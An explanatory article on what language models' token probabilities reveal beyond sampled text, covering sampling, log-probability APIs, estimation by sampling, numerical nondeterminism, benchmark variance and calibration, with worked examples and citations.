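# What a language model's token probabilities reveal that its sampled text does not

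## What is a token probability, and what does a sampled answer leave out?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A much simpler program then picks one token. A chatbot's reply is a long string of these picks, and the user normally doesn't see the probabilities behind them.

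Researchers treat a model's token probabilities as a measure of how strongly it favours an answer, look in them for traces of its training data, and use them to find replies that the model could easily have produced but didn't. These uses all depend on one calculation, which the model repeats for each token it writes.

### From a prompt to one token

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, works through the calculation with a toy customer-service agent. The text so far is "refund order please". The vocabulary has only four tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request.

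The network first turns the text into a list of numbers, $h$. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary it also holds a list $w_i$ of the same length and a constant $b_i$, both of which stay fixed once training ends. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up and then adding the constant gives the token's raw score, or logit:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

In the toy the four logits come out at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Logits can be negative and don't sum to anything in particular, so a function with the name softmax converts them into probabilities:

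$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Their sum is about 19.13, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. These four numbers are the output distribution. The ratio between any two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. At $T = 1$, a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

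$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator controls. A low temperature piles probability onto the leading token and a high one spreads it out, while the logits stay as they were. For the same toy agent, Hydari and Iqbal get:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
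| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Many systems also remove the least probable tokens before sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that sampling from the whole distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text. They attributed this to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together turn up too often. Their remedy, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens, which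 works badly at some positions because hundreds of words would fit in some contexts and only one or two in others.

With $p$ at 0.8 and the temperature at 1, the toy agent keeps "look up order" and "escalate", whose probabilities sum to 0.839, and rescales them to 0.76 and 0.24. It drops "ask for clarification", which had a probability of 0.14, so that option can't appear at that position however many times anyone repeats the request.

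The software then samples a token by generating a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. It selects the lookup if the number is below 0.76 and the escalation otherwise. It adds the selected token to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the next position. These steps repeat until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the finished string is called a completion.

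The draw is the only random step in this loop. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the network's computation is deterministic when the weights, the text and the numerical conditions are fixed (in commercial services, the numerical conditions can vary a little). So two people who send the same prompt and get different first words have usually drawn from very nearly the same distribution, and someone who could read that distribution would not need to draw from it.

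### The probability of a whole text

Each distribution depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a complete text is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the three tokens in a reply have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reply has a probability of 0.36, their product. For a text of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, the product is around $10^{-350}$, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to store, so the computer rounds it to zero. Working with logarithms avoids this problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the text's log-probability is 500 times ln 0.2, or about −805, which a computer can easily store. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means one chance in two, and −4.6 means one in a hundred.

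The probability of a long text means little on its own. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different texts of 20 tokens, so even an excellent answer may have a tiny probability. Comparing it with the probabilities of other texts is more informative, but longer texts are at a disadvantage because each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual corrections, such as dividing the sum by the number of tokens or bytes. A related measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. The 500-token text above has a perplexity of 5, the same as if the model had chosen among five equally likely tokens at every step.

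### Two models that both print "Yes"

Suppose an engineer asks two models whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry and tells them to answer yes or no. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume their vocabulary has only five tokens.

| Next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| No | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Probably | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| It | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Unclear | 0.01 | 0.002 |

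Both models output "Yes" every time under greedy decoding, so the engineer can't tell them apart by reading the answer or by asking again.

The printed word doesn't show the second most likely token. In both models that token is "No", but if it were "Probably", the engineer would need to respond differently. The printed word also doesn't show the margin between the top two tokens. "Yes" is 98 times as likely as "No" in model B but only 1.16 times as likely in model A, where a slightly different wording of the question might reverse the order. Nor does it show how the probability is spread across the whole vocabulary. The standard measure of spread is entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ with each token weighted by its own probability. Entropy is 0.90 for model A, equivalent to an even choice among about 2.5 tokens, and 0.12 for model B, equivalent to an even choice among about 1.1.

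Sampling repeatedly at a temperature above zero would recover some of this information, since model A would print "No" fairly often, but it would take many calls instead of one. These probabilities don't establish whether the bridge will hold, since model B could be wrong even at 0.98. Whether such probabilities track correctness is an empirical question.

### What an interface can return

Most people reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send a prompt and receive a reply. APIs differ in how much of the distribution they return with the text, and many return none of it.

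The smallest addition to sampled text is the log-probability of each token in it. For the bridge question, that would be −0.67 from model A and −0.02 from model B, which is enough to distinguish the two models. The engineer still wouldn't know how the other 49 per cent of model A's probability is distributed. "No" might have nearly all of it, or it might be spread over a thousand different first tokens.

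Top-k log-probabilities show part of what a sampled answer leaves out by listing the most likely tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, users can request up to 20 tokens per position but may receive fewer. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an illustrative list for one of Google's Gemini models, which classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot". "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, or roughly 97.9, 0.8 and 0.4 per cent. Dong sensibly suggests sending a case to a human reviewer when the top two scores are close. But his claim that the feature means the model's reasoning is no longer a black box goes too far, because the list gives the probability of each alternative without explaining how the model arrived at it.

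Top-k lists are also limited because each one after the first depends on the tokens already drawn. Once model A has printed "Yes", every later list contains only tokens that could continue that answer, so the lists don't show the explanation that would have followed "No".

The full distribution extends this list to every token in the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports no known production model whose API returned the complete set of logits. Open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, don't have this restriction. vLLM, an open-source program for running such models, returns log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary if the user sets the number of tokens to −1. It can also return them for up to 128 tokens that the user names, which is more efficient when only "Yes" and "No" matter.

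Reported token probabilities may differ from those used for sampling, so one has to check which are given. By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities from before it applies temperature, top-k and top-p. At temperature 0.5, for example, model A outputs "Yes" about 57 per cent of the time, but the default report still gives 0.51. vLLM has a setting that returns the adjusted values instead.

Prompt scoring lets the user choose the text as well. Instead of generating anything, the model reports the probability of words that the user supplies, even words it would almost never write. This is cheaper than it sounds, because one pass through the network yields a distribution for every position in its input. Biderman and colleagues set out the procedure:

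1. Join the question and the candidate answer, leaving off the answer's last token, which the network has to predict and doesn't need to read.
2. Run the joined text through the model once and keep the logits for the positions where the answer's tokens belong.
3. Turn these logits into log-probabilities, look up the one for each token of the answer, and add them up.

Software for multiple-choice tests often scores each possible answer in turn and counts the one with the highest log-probability as the model's choice, so no one has to extract an answer from free-form prose. The same scoring pass also shows whether greedy decoding would have produced the text word for word, which it would if every token was the most probable one at its position.

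Logit bias is a control, unlike the others, which are readouts. The user names a token and a number, and the system adds the number to that token's logit before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which effectively bans the token, to 100, which effectively forces it. Because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, a bias of $b$ multiplies the token's probability relative to every other token's by $e^b$. In model B, a bias of 4.6 on "No" is just enough to put it ahead of "Yes".

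The bias control returns no probabilities, but a user can still learn about them through it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) explains that a user can search for the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely one, and that this bias equals the gap in log-probability between that token and the one that was originally most likely.

### A ceiling for tokens outside the list

A top-k list often omits the token of interest. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They wanted the probability of each answer letter (A, B, C and so on) as the next token. At the time, OpenAI returned at most 100 log-probabilities per position, and AI21 Labs, the other provider in the study, returned at most 10, so a letter was sometimes missing from the list.

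Two facts limit how likely a missing token can be. All the unlisted tokens together share whatever probability the listed ones leave over. And no unlisted token can be more likely than the least likely token on the list, or it would have taken that token's place. The ceiling is the smaller of the two quantities:

$$p_{\text{unlisted}} \le \min\Big(1 - \sum_{\text{listed}} p_i,\;\; \min_{\text{listed}} p_i\Big)$$

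If the probabilities of the listed tokens sum to 0.97 and the smallest is 0.01, then 0.03 remains, but a missing token has a probability of at most 0.01 because it can't be more probable than the smallest listed token. If they sum to 0.995 instead, only 0.005 remains, so the missing token has a probability of at most 0.005.

Some APIs list the sampled token along with the top tokens, whatever its rank. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for an older interface, describes a reply that contains up to five top tokens plus the sampled one. A sampled token that isn't one of the top tokens might have a probability of 0.0001. That probability counts towards the sum but has to be left out of the minimum, because many unlisted tokens may be more likely.

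Santurkar and colleagues used the ceiling as their estimate for a missing letter. This always overestimates the letter's probability, which is harmless when the other letters hold most of the probability. When several letters are missing, though, the estimates can add up to more than the remainder. They then rescaled the answer letters (apart from refusals, which they treated separately) to sum to one, which discards everything the model might have written instead of a letter. To check that the result wasn't just noise, they measured how much probability the letters had held before rescaling. They found at least 30 per cent on average, and notably more for models tuned with human feedback, and judged this reasonable.

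For a rare token, the upper limit is much weaker evidence. A limit of 0.01 is compatible with a true probability of 0.009, at which the token would appear about once in 110 draws, and with one of 0.000000001, at which it would appear about once in a billion.

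## How many samples does it take to replace one reported probability?

Someone who can't see a token's probability can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token comes up. If it comes up in $k$ of $n$ completions, the estimate is $k/n$. Each completion is like one toss of a biased coin, so the usual statistics of coin tosses give the estimate's error.

One draw counts as 1 if the token appears and 0 if it doesn't, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root:

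$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the bridge example, model A gave "No" a probability of 0.44 and model B gave it 0.01. A hundred draws from model A have a standard error of 0.05, which is plenty to tell the two models apart. But an error of 0.005, which hardly matters beside 0.44, would swamp a probability of 0.001. For unlikely tokens the relative error is more useful, and dividing by $p$ gives it:

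$$\frac{\text{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Here $r$ is the relative error that one is willing to accept. The middle column below sets it at 10 per cent.

| True probability | Draws for 10 per cent relative error | Draws for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 127 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 2,995 |
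| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 3 million |

For small probabilities, the number of draws in the middle column always produces about 100 hits. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The 10 per cent error is one standard error, so about one estimate in three will miss by more than that. If the interface lists the token or can score it, a single request returns the probability that 99,900 draws only approximate.

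Often the count is zero. The chance of no hits in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives the largest $p$ that zero hits leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a token never appears in $n$ draws, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. Its true probability could therefore still be 0.03 after 100 draws, or 0.003 after 1,000. If the last entry in a top-k list has a probability of 0.01, no token missing from the list can have a higher probability. Setting the same limit on just one of those tokens by sampling would take about 300 draws in which it never appears.

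Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also point out that a sample average that is almost always 0 can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. They study how often randomly chosen prompts produce a given token under greedy decoding, but the same arithmetic applies here. They also test methods that do better than plain sampling.

### Less noise in benchmark scores

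A benchmark score is an average over questions, and chance enters it in two ways. The testers could have picked other questions, and the model could have drawn other answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these effects with the law of total variance. He treats the questions as a random selection from a much larger imaginary pool. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly, and the testers mark one sampled answer per question as right or wrong, the variance of the average score is:

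$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second is the coin-toss variance averaged over the questions. If testers can read $p_i$ from the output distribution, they can record it as the score instead of a 1 or a 0, which removes the second term.

If a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of a benchmark's 400 questions and a 0.5 chance on the other half, its expected score is 70 per cent. Each probability is 0.2 from the mean, so $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.04. The average of $p(1-p)$ is halfway between 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17.

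| How the testers score a question | Variance per question | Standard error of the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21 | 2.3 points |
| Average of ten sampled answers | 0.04 + 0.017 = 0.057 | 1.2 points |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.04 | 1.0 point |

Testers who sample one answer per question would need 2,100 questions to get the standard error down to one point. Sampling ten answers to each of 400 questions comes close to that, but it requires 4,000 completions, while reading the probabilities for the same questions takes 400 requests.

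Miller considers a case where the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. There $\text{Var}(p)$ is 1/12 and the coin-toss term is 1/6, so reading the probabilities cuts the variance by two-thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. Sampling two answers per question cuts it by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. The gain depends on the model and the questions. If every probability is close to 0 or 1, there is hardly any coin-toss variance to remove. If testers care only about these particular questions, and not a larger pool, the coin-toss term is their only source of error and reading the probabilities removes all of it.

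Comparisons between two models gain even more. When both models answer the same questions, the testers can subtract one model's score from the other's question by question, and the difficulty that the models share cancels out. Sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each model makes its own draws. Suppose both models have probabilities that spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The variance of the difference is 5/12 per question with one sampled answer from each model, and 1/12 with probabilities. (Miller prints 1/9 for the second figure, but his own formula gives 1/12.)

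Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the sampling noise. In one of his examples, the probabilities on true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and greedy decoding rounds each one to 0 or 1. The coin-toss term vanishes, but $\text{Var}(p)$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as with one sampled answer. If the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the rounding also moves the expected score from 67 to 75 per cent. Multiple-choice software that picks the answer with the highest log-probability does the same rounding, so it loses most of the variance reduction that the probabilities could provide.

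Such software measures something different, so this doesn't make it wrong. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on every true/false question scores 51 per cent by probability and 100 per cent under greedy decoding. The relevant figure depends on how people will run the model.

### Outcomes with more than one wording

The gain is largest when the outcome is a single token. Miller restricts his method to tests in which the model answers without first writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). When a model does write such steps, the probability of its final answer depends on which steps it sampled.

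Rating scales suit the method well. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) presented classification tasks as survey questions with answers from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, ended each prompt just before the digit, and read the negative log-probability of every digit on the scale. These values give the model's preferred rating and show how far its probability spreads over the others. Sampling could recover the same probabilities, but estimating one near 0.5 to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 draws.

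Even a one-word answer can be written as several different tokens. Katz gives the example of "Paris", which a model might write with or without a leading space or in capitals. If these versions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the model answers Paris 75 per cent of the time, though no single token has that probability. When there are only a few versions, adding their probabilities gives the total. Katz instead tries to keep the probability on one token by fixing the answer format and matching the spacing to normal text, and then checks whether other formats give similar results.

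Adding up the probabilities of individual replies doesn't work for an outcome like refusal, because a model can decline a request in more ways than anyone could list. Scoring ten typical refusals gives only a lower limit on the probability that the model refuses, and that limit may be far below the true figure. The evaluator can instead sample 100 replies and count the refusals. The standard error then depends on how common refusals are, regardless of how many wordings they come in. If the model refuses 30 per cent of the time, 100 replies give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Sampling is the better method for an outcome this common and varied, even when the interface returns every probability.

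### Noise in the reported number

In the comparison so far, we have treated a reported probability as exact, but identical requests to the same model can return slightly different values for reasons unrelated to the random sampling of tokens.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each logit depends on a great many additions, so small differences of this kind can arise at many points.

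The order of the sums can change between identical requests because providers process many users' requests together, in batches, to keep their chips busy. The software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so other customers' traffic affects the last digits of everyone's logits. Thinking Machines demonstrated this with a matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model. Repeating it 1,000 times with the same batch gave results that were identical down to the last bit, but computing one row alone gave a different result from computing the same row in a batch of 2,048.

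This is good evidence against the popular explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) offered that explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, but their measurements don't depend on it. They ran four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits, the probability of the leading token typically varied by 0.002 to 0.006 (one standard deviation). In FP16, which keeps slightly more digits, it varied by less than 0.001, and in the 32-bit format FP32 it barely varied.

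These are averages over many positions, and the probabilities at a single position can shift much more. In one run from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The two answers diverged from that point, even though both runs always took the most probable token.

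The gap between the two log-probabilities went from 0.125 to almost exactly zero. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can only store values in steps of 0.125. Lowering the logit of "know" by one step, and leaving the others unchanged, reproduces the second run's probabilities for both tokens almost exactly. So a difference of one step in one logit is probably enough to explain the swing of three percentage points.

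In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how this noise varies with the probability itself. They ran models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, 50 times per configuration, alongside changing sets of other prompts. For each of the ten most likely tokens at a position, they recorded the difference between its highest and lowest probability. About 90 per cent of these differences were below 0.01 per cent, and roughly 1 per cent of them were at least 5 per cent. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

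The noise in the logits, however, was about the same everywhere. This matters for unlikely tokens, because a small error $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$. As a share of $p$, the change is $(1-p)\delta$, which doesn't shrink when $p$ is small. With an error of 0.125, a probability of 0.5 is off by about 0.03, or 6 per cent of its value. A probability of 0.001 is off by only about 0.0001, but that is 12 per cent of its value. Variations near zero are small in absolute terms, as Fu and colleagues say, but judging whether an event is twice as likely in one model as in another requires the relative error.

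Setting this error equal to the standard error of a sampled estimate shows how many draws a noisy reading is worth:

$$n = \frac{1}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

If the typical error in a logit were as large as 0.125, one reported probability would be as precise as an estimate from about 256 samples at a probability of 0.5, about 6,500 at 0.01 and about 64,000 at 0.001. This noise would therefore remove much of the advantage for mid-range probabilities but leave most of it for rare tokens. It would hardly matter on a benchmark, where even an independent error of 0.03 on every question would add only 0.0009 to the variance of 0.04 in the 400-question example.

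Researchers cannot yet use the batch size to correct for this noise, because studies disagree about its effect. Fu and colleagues found more noise in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Their experiments differed in that Fu's team changed the accompanying prompts on a single chip and Yuan's team changed the type and number of chips, but neither paper resolves the disagreement.

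The model's operator can reduce the noise at its source. Yuan and colleagues report that using FP32 does this but takes roughly twice the memory and running time of BF16. They also offer a less demanding version that stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Thinking Machines recommends software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes batching as a reason the top token can change at temperature zero, so these remedies aren't yet universal.

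Customers of a commercial API can't choose the number format or the batch, but they can repeat a request and average the results. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and saw each token's log-probability fluctuate around an average. They treat each reading as a draw from its own distribution and compare averages to detect whether a provider has changed a model.

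Chauvin and colleagues tested this by making 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some changed by only a single step of extra training, and trying to tell each version from its original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, comparing ten readings of the log-probabilities for one token from each model scored 0.915. Comparing sampled texts of up to 50 tokens, with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, scored 0.670. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, which is too close to 0.915 to establish a difference. The researchers estimate that a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with sampled texts and $332 with the algebra questions.

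Averaging only helps while the model behind the API stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, which they couldn't confirm with the providers. If the changes were real, an average that spans one of them mixes readings from two different systems, no matter how many readings it includes.

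## Do the probabilities show how likely an answer is to be right?

Model B's 0.98 in the bridge example is the chance that it writes "Yes", not the chance that the bridge will hold. The two can still agree in practice, and a model is calibrated if they do. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers a calibrated model gives with a probability of 0.7 are right. Testers need many questions with known answers to check this, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

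### Scoring a set of probabilities

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers a probability of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a probability of 0.6, and two of those are right.

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, sorts a model's answers into bins by probability and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average probability. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A model with points at (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) is overconfident, because both points are below the diagonal.

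Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the vertical distances from the diagonal. Each bin $b$ counts in proportion to $n_b$, the number of answers in it, out of $N$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here that gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ of an answer and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

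$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

At 0.9, the four right answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

Ranking matters more to someone deciding which answers to double-check. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher probability in 12 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Ranking the answers at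 random would give 0.5 on average.

Keeping the same ten answers and changing only the probabilities shows how far these measures can come apart:

| Probabilities of the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.369 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help find the errors. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a system that guesses at random between two options, reports 50 per cent each time and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If a model's two original probabilities were replaced with 0.99 for the higher and 0.95 for the lower, they would be badly wrong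 as percentages but would rank the answers just as well.

The last row replaces each probability with the accuracy that the testers measured. Anyone with a set of marked answers can do this, and it will work on new questions that resemble the old ones. But replacing the probabilities cannot raise the AUROC if the answers stay in the same order, so poor ranking is a more serious fault than poor calibration and harder to fix.

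### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known early measurements are in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested four models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They took questions from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from several harder sets. Each prompt labelled the answer options with letters, and the researchers read the probability of each letter and sorted the probabilities into ten bins of equal size. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

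Calibration depended on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues say they wouldn't expect calibrated probabilities if the model couldn't see the options, because the probability would be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model picked that option too rarely. They note that a model choosing from a list only has to compare the options with each other. A probability of 0.9 on option B is therefore good evidence that B is a better answer than the other options, but weaker evidence that B is right.

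OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, OpenAI binned the answer choices A to D by the log-probability the model gave them and plotted the accuracy in each bin. After pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, GPT-4's probabilities generally matched its accuracy. After post-training, they matched much less well. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

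The same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in two models from one company. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time. For its predecessor GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5's probabilities still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, and 0.85 for the later GPT-4o on 5,000 trivia questions.

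Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers, receives scores based on human preferences, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. To see why this can distort the probabilities, suppose that "Yes" is right in 70 per cent of the cases that the model can't tell apart, and let $q$ be the probability that it gives to "Yes". Pre-training penalises the model by the negative log-probability of whatever actually came next, so the average penalty is:

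$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.7$, which is the true frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another one. Now suppose that the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is:

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The average reward is highest at $q = 1$, where the model always writes "Yes" and earns 0.70. A model that writes "Yes" 70 per cent of the time earns 0.58. The reward therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on its best guess, even when that guess is doubtful. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its original probabilities, which keeps them from reaching 1.

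If this explanation is right, the damage should depend on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three relatives of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. One is the base model. Another has had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers under the same penalty as in pre-training. The third has also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two did better. (The paper measures calibration over the meanings of answers, not single tokens, a distinction that matters more for free text.)

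*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applied all three methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and used the same training questions for each. Further supervised training lowered the model's average ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879, so a model can recover calibration it lost in reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because the model became more accurate.

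Some evidence indicates that fine-tuning doesn't always hurt calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models in the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, which read images as well as text, and found that after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. The paper suggests that calibration may not be directly tied to fine-tuning. But LLaVA's fine-tuning is supervised, so this result fits the account above quite well.

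A simple adjustment can sometimes correct poor calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also tested an RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated, and found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. A user can do the same with reported log-probabilities by dividing them by 2.5, converting them back into probabilities and rescaling these to sum to one. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.98 to 0.83. The researchers warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a more complex correction that uses the pre-trained version as a reference and doesn't change the finished model's parameters.

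The 2025 and 2026 training comparisons all used small open-weight models, because the experiments require a model's probabilities at several stages of training, and only the developer of a closed model has those. OpenAI's plots are a rare case of a company publishing the comparison for its own flagship model. The size of the effect in a model of 4 or 7 billion parameters may not carry over to the largest models of 2026, although the argument about rewards doesn't depend on model size.

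### Asking the model how sure it is

People who can't see the token probabilities can ask the model to write a confidence level next to its answer, such as "80 per cent". That figure is also sampled text, and it need not match the token probabilities.

Tian and colleagues compared the two for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the open-weight Llama 2 70B, on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4, where lower is better:

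| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability, estimated by sampling | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
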